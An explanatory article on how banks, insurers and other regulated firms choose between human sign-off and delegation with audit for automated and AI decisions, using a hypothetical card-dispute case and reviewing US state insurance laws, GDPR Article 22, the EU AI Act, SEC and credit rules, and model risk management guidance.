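# Human sign-off or delegation with audit for automated decisions in regulated firms

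## What sign-off and delegation with audit are

Banks, insurers and other regulated firms use software, and increasingly AI, to make decisions about customers, such as whether to grant a loan, pay a claim, block a payment or refund a charge. A firm can require a person to approve each decision before it takes effect, which is called sign-off. Alternatively, it can let the system decide alone within written limits and have people check the results later, which is called delegation with audit.

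Both arrangements are older than AI. A bank uses sign-off when it requires a second clerk to release every large payment. An insurer uses delegation with audit when it lets claims handlers settle small claims alone and rereads some of the files at the end of the month. Sign-off is meant to stop wrong decisions before they do harm, but it takes staff time and delays every case, including the great majority that were right. Audit takes less time per decision because people read only some of the decisions, but they find mistakes after those mistakes have already affected customers.

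### One dispute, handled both ways

In a hypothetical card dispute, a customer tells her bank that a shop charged her $180 for headphones that never arrived, and she wants the money back. The bank's AI system reads her complaint, the shop's reply and the courier's delivery record, and wrongly concludes that she received the parcel. The courier had left it at another address.

Under sign-off, the system's conclusion is a proposal. It waits in a queue until a reviewer checks the proposed refusal against the evidence and approves it, changes it to a refund or asks for more information. The customer hears nothing until then. The record holds the proposal, the reviewer's name, the time and the outcome. Some firms use layered sign-off, in which a maker prepares the decision, a checker reviews it and an approver releases it, and the record names all three. The refusal still goes out if all of them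 overlook the address.

Under delegation with audit, the refusal goes out within minutes, without anyone at the bank seeing it. People at the bank have seen and agreed to the mandate, which is the written statement of what the system may decide, within which limits, and when it must stop or ask a person. Suppose the mandate allows the system to refuse disputes of up to $500 where the courier's record is complete. The bank logs the evidence the system used, the version that ran, the part of the mandate that covered the case, and the decision. Some weeks later, an auditor may draw this dispute in a sample, read the evidence from the start and notice the address. If so, the bank refunds the customer. If the same fault could have affected others, it also opens a look-back, a review of past decisions to identify and compensate everyone affected. If the auditor doesn't draw the case, the mistake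 stands unless the customer complains.

Under either arrangement, the bank answers to the customer and the regulator for an error. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"* says that a United States bank stays responsible for an improper action whether an AI system or an employee produced it. Within the bank, sign-off gives each case a reviewer, who can too easily take all the blame despite perhaps having had only three minutes and a confident recommendation on the screen. Under delegation, no one reviews each case, so the executive who owns the mandate answers for errors. That executive mainly has to explain whether the system is wrong more often than the bank agreed to accept, and how long it took to find out, rather than why a particular refusal was wrong. A firm that cannot name this executive has stopped overseeing its decisions rather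 than delegated them.

### The forms in between

Much of the writing on this subject uses two terms from engineering. With a human in the loop, a person reviews and approves an output or action before anyone uses it. With a human on the loop, a person monitors a running system and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, makes the same distinction in a framework for its examiners. ("Super intelligence" is the current United States government's term for AI.) Sign-off is the human in the loop applied to decisions. The OCC (2026) gives an example in a footnote, which discloses that AI helped prepare the framework and that a human "reviewed, edited, and approved" the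 content.

A human on the loop monitors the whole system rather than reviewing individual decisions. At the invented bank, she would watch how many disputes the system refuses each hour and suspend it if refusals doubled. She would not catch the error about the headphones, because she does not read files, but she might notice a thousand such errors arriving together, which reviewers reading one file at a time could easily miss.

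Under escalation, the system decides most cases and passes to a person those that meet a stated condition, such as a high amount or a sign of fraud. Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, suggests in The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* that a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty may deserve human judgment, while an agent that assembles documents within tight permissions may not. The Financial Stability Board, which sets standards for financial supervision worldwide, now wants firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an AI agent must seek approval, according to CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI*. Escalated cases get sign-off and the rest are delegated, so the choice of condition matters a great deal. If the system passes on only the cases it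 rates as uncertain, it will still decide those where it is certain but wrong, as it was about the headphones.

Under delayed execution with a right to stop, a decision takes effect unless a reviewer cancels it in time, whereas sign-off requires the reviewer's approval first. For example, a system might make a decision at noon that takes effect at six, and a reviewer can cancel it in between. SAS's *The need for AI safeguards with human-in-the-loop systems* (2025) describes a loosely related arrangement, the "parallel" stop, in which the software requests a person's approval while continuing its other work. SAS, a software vendor, notes that the reviewer can go to lunch and approve the request afterwards, but that critical work may meanwhile go without the oversight it needs.

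These forms are easiest to tell apart by what happens on a day when no reviewer turns up. Under sign-off, nothing leaves the bank and customers wait. Under escalation, the difficult cases pile up while the rest go through. Under delayed execution, every decision takes effect at six o'clock as if someone had agreed to it, and a system with a human on the loop keeps running unwatched. Only sign-off stops everything, which is a real protection when decisions are hard to undo but mostly a nuisance otherwise.

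Sales language hides these differences. Prove AI's *Four arrangements, one name*, a vendor's blog post, lists what suppliers sell as "human in the loop": approval before action, escalation of exceptions, spot checks on a sample, and confirmation after the fact. Under the taxonomy it applies, only approval before action counts as human in the loop, which seems right. It also classes spot checks as human on the loop. That is harder to accept if being on the loop means being able to intervene, because a person who samples last week's decisions can correct them but not stop them, which makes such checks a form of audit.

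### Approving a system and approving a decision

A firm can approve a system or a single decision, and people in firms often say "a human approved it" without saying which. System approval is permission for a system to operate on a decision class, meaning a group of decisions similar enough in stakes, reversibility and law for one rule to govern them. The firm gives it once before launch and again after each significant change. Decision approval is permission for one decision to take effect, and the firm gives it separately for each decision. Sign-off is decision approval. Delegation with audit removes decision approval, so the firm has to rely much more on system approval.

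The people who give these approvals ask different questions and need different evidence. A committee that approves the dispute system wants to know how often it is wrong, on which kinds of dispute, and whether the bank can accept those errors. It may properly approve a system that it knows will make mistakes. A reviewer handling the headphones dispute wants to know whether this refusal is right, and an average error rate doesn't help with that. The reviewer also can't easily see the patterns of error that the committee should be looking for. If the system refuses disputes over cancelled subscriptions slightly too often, each refusal may look reasonable on its own, and the fault appears only when someone compares several hundred of them.

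Firms can mistake system approval for decision approval, and the reverse. A bank may tell a complaining customer that its decisions have human approval when it means only that a committee approved the system months earlier. Or it may put a poorly tested system into use on the grounds that staff approve every output, treating sign-off as a substitute for validation, the assessment of whether a model is sound and fit for its intended use. The reviewers are then the only defence against faults they are badly placed to see. The distinction also matters for legal questions. A rule that a person must decide a customer's case concerns decision approval, while a supervisor who asks for evidence of testing is asking about system approval.

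If a system needs approval once and again after changes, the workload depends on what counts as a change. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validation at a single point in time may not be enough for a system whose behaviour shifts with model updates, new prompts or a supplier's modifications. McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* reports that firms often need to adjust agents in live use every couple of days. No committee can meet that often, so the firm has to write down in advance which adjustments need a new approval, which need only a test, and who decides when it is unclear.

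A move from sign-off to delegation is itself such a change, even if the code stays the same. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) reports a speech in which Michael Hsu, then the acting head of the OCC, described how this happened in electronic trading. The technology first supplied inputs to human decisions, then worked as a co-pilot, and finally acted as an agent on people's behalf. He said AI in banks was following the same course. Because the risks of weak controls rise steeply along the way, he wanted banks to settle controls and accountability before starting each new phase. In McKinsey's *Banking and AI*, McKinsey partner Saptarshi Ganguly expects much the same progression, with humans in the loop at first and more autonomy over time. The danger is that a firm moves to delegation without deciding to. Reviewers approve nearly everything, someone shortens the review, someone else makes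 approval the default, and the bank has delegated the decision even though no one approved a system to make it.

### Decision audit, internal audit and the three lines of defence

The word "audit" can be confusing here because banks already have internal auditors. A decision audit is the later review of a sample of individual decisions to estimate error rates and find faults. It might show, for example, what share of last month's disputes the system wrongly refused, and that most of these errors occurred where the courier's record was ambiguous. Internal audit is the firm's independent assurance function, which checks whether controls work, including the decision audit. An internal auditor would ask whether the sample was fair, whether reviewers could see the system's answer before forming their own, and whether anyone acted on last quarter's findings.

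Financial firms usually arrange these duties in three lines of defence. The first line is the business that takes the risk and runs the daily controls, here the card-disputes department. The second line is risk management and compliance, which set the rules and challenge how the business follows them. The third line is internal audit, which reports to the board, usually through its audit committee, on whether the other two do their work. The first line can run a decision audit, or the second line can run it for more independence. Internal audit should not run it, because it would then have to assess its own work. The OCC's framework also treats performance monitoring and internal audit as separate components.

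### Why the choice presses now

For a long time, a firm could avoid choosing between sign-off and delegation with audit. If a model produced a score and an employee made the decision, sign-off was already part of the employee's job. AI agents, which plan and carry out steps with tools or system permissions, remove that employee from the routine work. An agent on the dispute desk might request the shop's evidence, grant a temporary credit, write to the customer and close the file, and a person could have to approve each step. In McKinsey's illustration of a customer opening a bank account, five to seven agents do the work and two to four teams of people oversee them. Adding volume is also cheap. In another of McKinsey's examples, an agent that onboards 2,500 customers a year costs $10,000 to $15,000, and doubling the number of customers raises that only to between $15,000 and $20,000.

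A reviewer who can read fifty files properly in a day cannot read five hundred when the system starts producing that many. The firm can hire more reviewers, let the queue grow, choose which files to read, or accept that people will approve files they have hardly looked at. It is unclear how many firms have reached this point. CNA mentions growing interest in agents among financial institutions, but Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about claims of adoption because the term has no clear definition and returns are hard to measure.

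Writers often use one McKinsey figure to show the size of the problem. Pan's opinion piece in The Business Times cites McKinsey as finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable run costs of a banking customer-service agent, against 20 to 25% for tokens, the units of text by which AI suppliers bill. The source is *Where AI agents pay off*, which meshIQ's *Why most enterprise AI agent programs overspend and what actually fixes it* dates to August 2026. McKinsey itself is more guarded, saying that tokens "frequently" account for 20 to 25% of variable costs in such a task. It counts infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent separately, as fixed costs, so oversight's share of the whole bill is smaller than 70%, perhaps much smaller at low volumes. McKinsey's article describes no sample and no method beyond its analysis and client work. meshIQ, which sells software,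 nonetheless presents the figure as what happens "in real deployments".

Pan uses the figure to warn against applying human approval too broadly, but it does not measure the cost of sign-off. McKinsey does not say how many of the customer-service agent's cases people read. For customer onboarding, a related task, it expects experts to review 10 to 20% of runs. If the review rate is similar in customer service, oversight dominates variable costs even though most cases go unread, and approving every case would cost far more. Oversight's share of costs also rises when tokens get cheaper, even if people do no more reviewing. The figure supports the modest claim that people's time can easily cost more than computing. Whether that time is worth paying for depends on how many errors it removes and what those errors cost, and McKinsey gives neither.

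### The figures for the invented bank

The example of the bank with the headphones dispute can use assumed values for those missing quantities. The values come from no real firm and are there to show the reasoning about cost.

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Card disputes the AI system decides | 20,000 a month |
| Share of its decisions that are wrong | 2% |
| Average cost of a wrong decision | $150 |
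| Cost of one sign-off review | $6 |
| Share of errors that a sign-off review catches | half |
| Cost of one full audit review | $20 |
| Share of errors that a full audit review finds | all, as a first assumption |

A wrong decision can be a refund the bank should have refused or a wrongful refusal like the one over the headphones, and $150 is the average over both. The $6 pays for a few minutes' review with the system's proposal in view. The $20 pays for a slower audit in which the auditor works through the evidence afresh, so it finds more. Assuming that the audit finds every error is too generous, since auditors overlook things as well, but it keeps the first comparison simple. The catch rate of one half, the share of the system's wrong decisions that a reviewer identifies and corrects, is the figure most open to argument. Few banks could state their own rate, and a firm that has never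 measured it does not know how many errors its $6 reviews correct.

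## Checking where the law requires a human decision

A firm choosing between sign-off and delegation should check the law first, because the law requires a human to make some types of decision. If a statute reserves a decision to a doctor, the firm can't delegate it to software, even if the software is cheaper or more accurate.

Few laws require a person to make the decision. Others only let the affected person demand a human review afterwards, or require the firm to keep people in a position to oversee the system. A few require automatic limits, and approving cases one by one does not satisfy them. One decision can fall under several of these rules. Many of them apply only to refusals, so a firm may need human sign-off to turn a customer down but be free to delegate the decision to accept her.

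### Decisions that a person must make

American health insurance has the clearest examples. Insurers often decide before treatment whether it is medically necessary (prior authorization), and they make similar decisions about bills afterwards. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) requires an insurer's medical director to "individually review" each denial based on medical necessity before the insurer issues it. The director must exercise independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source". The law took effect after June 30, 2026.

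This law requires an individual review before each denial, so neither an audit a month later nor a single click approving a hundred denials would satisfy it. An earlier House version of the bill would have barred AI from denying claims on any ground that involves medical judgment. The enacted text doesn't mention AI and applies equally to a recommendation from software, a nurse or an outside contractor. It restricts only denials, so an insurer could let software approve every request it receives without violating this act.

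California's law does name AI. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 1120* (2024), an online archive's copy, software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and individual circumstances. The ban on delay affects escalation, because a system that moves doubtful requests into a slow queue may itself be delaying care. Reviewers normally have five business days once the insurer has the information it needs, or 72 hours if the patient faces an imminent and serious threat to her health. A written denial to the treating doctor must include the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible, which gives that professional a good reason to read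 the file before deciding.

California law is less clear on whether software may approve requests. One provision lets a health plan's ordinary staff approve them, while another allows only a licensed professional to make any "determination of medical necessity". The second provision refers back to the rule on denials and modifications, so software may probably approve requests, but an insurer that automates approvals in California is relying on that interpretation. The act also requires periodic review of the software's performance and outcomes, so the insurer needs both an audit and human sign-off.

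Digital Health Insights reports that nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions by April 2026. National Law Review's *Additional States Continue Legislative Trend with New Laws* (2026) describes four recent ones, which the table lists alongside Arizona's and California's.

| State | Who must decide or take part in a medical-necessity denial | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | The medical director, reviewing each denial | After June 30, 2026 |
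| California | A licensed physician or other competent licensed professional | January 1, 2025 |
| Georgia | A qualified human reviewer, with a clinical peer taking part | January 1, 2027 |
| Iowa | A qualified reviewer or clinical peer; AI may do the initial review | July 1, 2026 |
| Utah | An individual exercising independent medical judgment | January 1, 2027 |
| Washington | A licensed physician or health professional | June 11, 2026 |

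A large share of patients fall outside these laws. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026) explains that ERISA, a federal statute on employee benefits, generally exempts private employers' self-funded plans from state insurance law. Most workers with employer insurance are in such plans. ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of their claims, but no regulator has yet explained what that means when AI does the reviewing. In one case that KFF describes, the Department of Labor accused a claims administrator of denying claims in bulk without judging medical necessity in each, and the administrator settled. For Medicare Advantage, the private plans within the federal programme for older people, federal rules require a health professional to review denials based on medical necessity. An insurer that runs several kinds of plan may therefore have to check a patient's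 plan before it knows whether software may deny her coverage.

The state laws may also change. According to WUSF's *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* (2026), an executive order of December 2025 seeks to override most state efforts to govern AI. The Trump administration has since asked Congress for legislation that would do so but spare general consumer protection laws. KFF says it is unclear whether the federal government can displace the insurance rules. Arizona's law might be harder to challenge as an AI law because it doesn't mention AI.

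A more basic weakness is that a legal duty to review does not ensure a careful review. Daniel Schwarcz, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, told KFF Health News that most of the state legislation he had seen requires human sign-off without specifying what that means. An insurer could put a doctor's name on every denial without providing the kind of review legislators wanted. Patients have already sued Cigna, a large insurer, over denials that its doctors allegedly approved with little or no review.

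California's latest law gives the human reviewer a more specific task, though it covers a firm's employees rather than its customers. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026, and it takes effect on July 1, 2027. Under the statutory text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated decision system to discipline or dismiss someone. An employer that relies primarily on the system's output must have a person corroborate the decision, using the underlying data or other evidence such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If that person cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The reviewer therefore has to find evidence that supports the decision, and checking for obvious mistakes is not enough.

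A bank in California that uses software to score its call-centre staff, or to flag traders for misconduct, would have to follow this procedure before dismissing anyone primarily because of the output. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies". Once someone has shown that the employer used the software for the decision, the employer has to prove that it did not primarily rely on it, or that it followed the rules on corroboration and notice. Either is difficult to prove without a record of what the reviewer looked at, so calling the software one factor among several may not be enough. The law does not cover hiring or promotion, which were in the broader bill that Newsom vetoed in 2025, as National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* notes.

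### Decisions that a person can demand to have reviewed

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, prohibits some fully automated decisions, with exceptions. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. One example in the regulation's preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

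A firm may still make such a decision automatically if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. When the firm relies on contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must itself lay down suitable safeguards.

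A lender with a valid exception to Article 22 can delegate, provided a refused applicant can reach a person who can change the result. A lender without one needs a person genuinely involved in each decision, much as an insurer does in Arizona. It cannot wait for customers to object. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in November 2025, so a firm should check the text in force before relying on an exception.

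In the SCHUFA case, *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that the lenders, not SCHUFA, made the decisions. The German court that referred the case was concerned that, if only the lender made a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of the logic behind the score, and the lender couldn't give her one because it didn't know the logic.

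The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as the decision. According to the law firm Michalsons, the court ruled that a credit agency makes an automated individual decision when it produces a score on which a third party "draws strongly" to establish, implement or terminate a contract. The CJEU left the German court to decide whether national law authorised such scoring. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* stresses the finding that too low a score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". On this reading, bank staff made no difference because they were following the score.

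The SCHUFA ruling is a warning for any firm that relies on a human step to keep its decisions outside Article 22. The case concerned an agency and a separate lender, and the ruling did not settle how much review by the lender would have been enough. Applying it to a bank whose staff approve the proposals of its own software is therefore an argument by analogy. The argument seems strong, since a clerk who always follows the bank's software adds no more to the decision than one who always follows SCHUFA's score. If a court accepted it, the bank could find that it had been making solely automated decisions for years, with no exception to rely on and no way for customers to contest them. It would have been safer to delegate the decisions openly and give customers a way to have them reviewed.

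### What makes human involvement meaningful

European data protection authorities addressed token reviewers before SCHUFA. Their joint body at the time, the Article 29 Working Party, advised in its *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018) that a firm cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

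The United Kingdom's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) sets a similar test, under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the act's rules, which took effect on 5 February 2026, replaced a general ban with a more permissive system built on safeguards. A firm must tell people about a significant automated decision and let them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health data. A British lender can therefore refuse loans automatically in most cases if it provides these safeguards, while a lender in the EU must first find an exception that applies.

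The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), has explained the test further in draft guidance. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026) dates the current draft to 31 March 2026, and the law firm Edwin Coe expected a final version later in the year, followed by a statutory code. Under the draft, according to Inside Privacy, the reviewer should be trained to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. Designing or building the system does not count as involvement because that work comes before any real decision, and approving the system would fall short for the same reason. An audit would also fall short because, according to Chambers, a person must be able to influence the decision before it takes effect. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) mentions evidence that firms have applied the test inconsistently.

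Counting how often reviewers depart from the software tells a bank little about whether their involvement is meaningful. The invented bank's system gets 2% of disputes wrong, so a perfect reviewer would agree with it 98% of the time. A reviewer who catches half the errors and never reverses a correct decision would agree 99% of the time, and one who approves everything unread would agree 100% of the time. All three follow the system "in almost all cases". A bank that wants to defend its reviewers needs evidence that they had the file, the time and the authority to disagree, and that they do disagree when the system is wrong.

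### Systems that people must be able to oversee

The EU's AI Act requires firms to have people who can oversee a high-risk system, but for most such systems it does not require anyone to approve each decision. Its list of high-risk uses includes assessing individuals' creditworthiness and setting their credit scores, with an exception for fraud detection. It also includes risk assessment and pricing for individuals in life and health insurance. Motor and home insurance are not on the list, and the insurance entry does not mention claims handling.

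Article 14 requires the supplier to design the system so that the people who oversee it can understand what it can and cannot do, notice when it behaves oddly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Under Article 26, the firm that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its logs.

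A bank that scores loan applicants could meet these duties with a human on the loop, such as a small team that watches refusal rates, reads doubtful files, reverses wrong refusals and can halt the system at any time. Another part of Article 14 supports this reading. It generally forbids users of systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data to act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. The legislators wrote no such rule for credit or insurance.

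Article 22 of the GDPR would still apply to the same loan refusal, even with this kind of oversight. The bank would therefore also need to qualify for one of the article's exceptions and give the applicant a way to have the decision reviewed.

The oversight duties for these uses were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). For AI built into products that other EU safety laws regulate, they start on 2 August 2028. Article 22 already applies, so a lender that waits for the AI Act before arranging human review may already be in breach.

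### Limits that must work automatically

In securities trading, human approval of every order would often be too slow to be useful. The United States Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its Market Access Rule (Rule 15c3-5) in 2010. The rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or let customers trade through their connection. It requires controls that block any order that would exceed a credit or capital threshold the broker set in advance, has a price or size outside appropriate limits, or looks like a duplicate.

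Suppose a broker has set a customer's limit at $10 million, and the customer's orders so far come to $9.8 million. The customer's program then sends another order for $300,000. The control has to block that order before it reaches the exchange, so an employee's review that evening would be too late. The control also has to be automatic, because the program may be sending hundreds of orders a second. The rule does not require anyone to approve the orders that pass.

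The rule still requires people to approve the system of controls. The broker must choose the thresholds, keep the controls under its direct and exclusive control, with narrow exceptions, and review their effectiveness at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. A broker without such controls cannot meet the rule by having a trader confirm each order on a screen. The SEC brought its first case under the rule against Knight Capital, a broker whose faulty software sent large numbers of unintended orders to the market in 2012.

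### Refusals of credit in the United States

American credit law does not require a person to make the decision, though its rules on notice and reasons are easy to misread that way. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender to notify an applicant of its decision, normally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If the lender refuses, it must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Citing the lender's internal standards, or saying that she failed to reach a qualifying score, is not enough.

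A lender may let software refuse an application without human approval if the software identifies the true reasons and the letter states them. If nobody can explain why the model refused an application, having a loan officer approve the refusal adds the cost of a review without fixing the legal problem, because the applicant still has no valid reasons.

### A procedure for each decision class

A firm can combine these checks into a short procedure and should run it for each decision class in each jurisdiction, separately for favourable and unfavourable outcomes.

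1. Find out whether any law reserves this outcome to a person, and whether that person needs a particular qualification. If so, use sign-off, with a reviewer who meets the legal description.
2. In the EU or the UK, ask whether the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. If it does, identify the exception or permission that allows automation and set up human review on request. If there is none, involve a person meaningfully before the decision takes effect.
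3. Check whether the AI Act lists the use as high-risk. If it does, appoint people who can override and stop the system, whichever arrangement the firm chooses.
4. Look for limits that the law requires before an action takes effect, and build them into the system.
5. List the investigations, reasons and deadlines that the customer is entitled to, and test whether the arrangement can deliver them.
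6. Record which version of each law the answers rest on, with any future start dates, and repeat the check when one changes.

The card disputes come out differently on the two sides of the Atlantic. If the customer with the missing headphones paid by credit card in the United States, her bank has to follow Regulation Z, which implements the Truth in Lending Act. When a customer properly notifies the bank that goods never arrived, it may not reject her claim unless it has conducted a reasonable investigation and determined that the shop delivered or sent them as agreed. It must normally resolve the dispute within two billing cycles, and never later than 90 days, and explain a refusal in writing. The regulation doesn't require a person to investigate or decide. (Debit cards come under Regulation E, which also requires an investigation of unauthorised or incorrect transfers.)

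The American bank may therefore delegate both refunds and refusals under these federal rules. It should still check state law, since KFF notes that Colorado and Utah have added general AI protections to their consumer laws. The harder legal question is whether the system's investigation is reasonable. If the system treats every courier scan as proof of delivery and never compares the addresses, the bank may be breaking the rule in thousands of disputes at once. Regulation B does not apply when the bank refuses a refund, but it could apply if the bank then closed the customer's account or cut her credit limit.

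In the EU, the AI Act's high-risk list does not include card disputes, unless the bank also uses the result to judge creditworthiness. It is less clear whether Article 22 of the GDPR applies. A refused refund of $180 will probably not affect most customers as seriously as a refused loan, and they can still pursue their claim against the shop. It might affect someone with very little money that seriously, and the bank cannot easily tell from the file which customers are in that position. Some disputes also reveal sensitive information, such as a payment to a fertility clinic. Even where an exception applies, Article 22 generally forbids automated decisions based on such data without explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest, so the mandate should send those disputes to a person.

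A cautious bank in the EU would delegate refunds, which customers have no reason to contest, but keep human sign-off for refusals until its lawyers have decided whether Article 22 applies and, if so, which exception covers the refusals. Where Article 22 applies, a right to later review does not make delegation lawful without an exception. A British bank can usually delegate refusals too, as long as a customer who objects can reach someone who will reread the courier's record and has the power to refund her.

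## Applying model risk management in a United States bank

Even if no law requires a person to decide a national bank's card disputes, the bank still has to deal with its supervisor. American supervisors have approached automated decisions mainly through model risk management, the practices a firm uses to develop, validate, approve, monitor and govern the models it relies on. This process requires people to approve the system at several points, but not its individual decisions. The supervisors let the bank choose between sign-off and delegation, and in 2026 they loosened many of their related expectations.

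### What each step controls

The hypothetical bank would start by entering its dispute system in an inventory, a list of every model in use with its owner, purpose, version and supplier. A bank can't test or suspend a system it doesn't know it has. National Law Review warns that a supplier may add AI to a product the bank already uses without the bank understanding how the risk has changed. The bank would then give the system a risk tier, which determines how much effort the later steps deserve, because a model that sorts internal mail needs less scrutiny than one that refuses refunds.

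In development testing, the builders run the system on old disputes whose right answers they know, including awkward ones, such as an order that the shop split into two parcels or a courier record with a neighbour's signature. People who did not build the system then validate it. They measure its accuracy again and examine whether its reasoning makes sense, which supervisors call conceptual soundness. The failure to compare addresses in the headphones dispute is a fault in reasoning, but the system's average accuracy will still look good because most parcels reach the right address.

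A committee or senior manager then decides whether the bank may use the system, and can attach conditions such as the $500 limit on refusals.

Once the system is live, staff monitor its inputs and behaviour. If the courier changes the format of its records, refusals may jump overnight even though nobody at the bank has changed the code. Staff also carry out outcomes analysis, which compares a model's predictions with what happened. If a loan model predicted that 2% of a group of borrowers would default within a year and 4% did, the bank knows that the model underestimates the risk of default in that group.

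Outcomes analysis is harder when the bank can't see how a decision turned out. A lender never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. At the dispute desk, a customer who gives up after a wrongful refusal leaves a closed file that looks the same as one from a correct refusal, and a customer who received a refund she wasn't owed is unlikely to report it. The bank has to produce the missing results itself through a decision audit, so it needs one even if it keeps sign-off.

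Change control determines which model changes must go back through testing and approval. Internal audit then checks whether the other steps took place, for example by comparing the version in use with the version the validators tested.

In a typical bank, people approve the model risk management policy, each system's launch, its material changes, and any exceptions, such as urgent use of a model before validation is complete. These approvals cover systems rather than individual decisions, so a bank could carry out every step properly and run the dispute desk with either human sign-off or delegation with audit.

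### SR 11-7 and effective challenge

SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued jointly in April 2011, was the main text on model risk management for fifteen years. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many state-chartered banks, adopted it in 2017. The agencies wrote that model risk arises when a model is wrong or when people use a sound model for a purpose it doesn't suit. The invented bank would have the second problem if it tested its system on missing parcels and then let it decide disputes about cancelled subscriptions.

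The best-known idea in SR 11-7 is effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. The agencies thought it depended on incentives, competence and influence. A validator whose bonus depends on the launch date has the wrong incentives. One who has never worked with payment disputes may lack the competence to notice that a courier's scan proves little. Even a competent validator with the right incentives has no influence if the business can ignore the report.

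The agencies asked for effective challenge of models rather than of each decision, but its three conditions are also a good test of sign-off. A reviewer who has a target of 150 files a day, no training in courier records and a manager who queries every reversal cannot challenge decisions effectively, even though her name appears on each refusal.

SR 11-7 also described overrides, in which staff ignore, alter or reverse a model's output, as a sign that the model was not performing as intended or had limitations. It advised banks to examine the reasons for overrides, track how the overridden cases turned out, and consider rebuilding a model if overrides were frequent or consistently improved the results.

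At the invented bank, the system gets 400 of its 20,000 monthly disputes wrong, and reviewers who catch half of those errors produce 200 correct overrides. If 120 of the 200 involve a mismatched address, the bank has found a fault worth fixing, and the fix would also prevent similar errors that reviewers miss. A bank that files its overrides without reading them pays for the reviews but gets only part of the benefit. When a bank moves to delegation, reviewers stop producing these overrides, so the bank has to use the audit to find such faults.

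### The guidance of April 2026

On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a joint text. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, and the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), or Bulletin 2026-13, are those agencies' cover letters to it. The agencies also withdrew a 2021 statement on banks' anti-money-laundering models, and the OCC withdrew its handbook on model risk and a 1997 bulletin on credit scoring.

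The agencies now define a model as a complex quantitative method, system or approach that "applies statistical, economic, or financial theories" to turn input data into quantitative estimates. The 2011 definition did not include the word "complex". The agencies exclude simple arithmetic, such as a spreadsheet calculation, and rule-based software that uses no such theory. A statistical score that estimates how likely a customer is to repay would normally be a model, but a fixed rule that refunds every dispute under $25 would not, regardless of how much money it paid out.

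The guidance covers model development and use, validation and monitoring (including outcomes analysis), and governance and controls, with further considerations for suppliers' products. The principles that the OCC highlights in its bulletin all concern the model and the people responsible for it, not the approval of individual decisions.

The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller banks with many complex models or with activities outside traditional community banking. The OCC had already eased its approach to small banks in 2025, when it clarified that its guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. It also promised not to give a bank negative feedback solely for the frequency or scope of its validation, according to ABA Banking Journal's *OCC to ease examination,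 licensing requirements for community banks* (2025).

The new guidance also has weaker status, because the agencies set no enforceable standards in it and the OCC says that failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". It therefore cannot require a bank to sign off decisions or validate a model. Legislation can still impose such requirements. Regulation B, for instance, requires a lender that uses an applicant's age as a predictive factor in a credit score to have a statistically sound system and revalidate it periodically.

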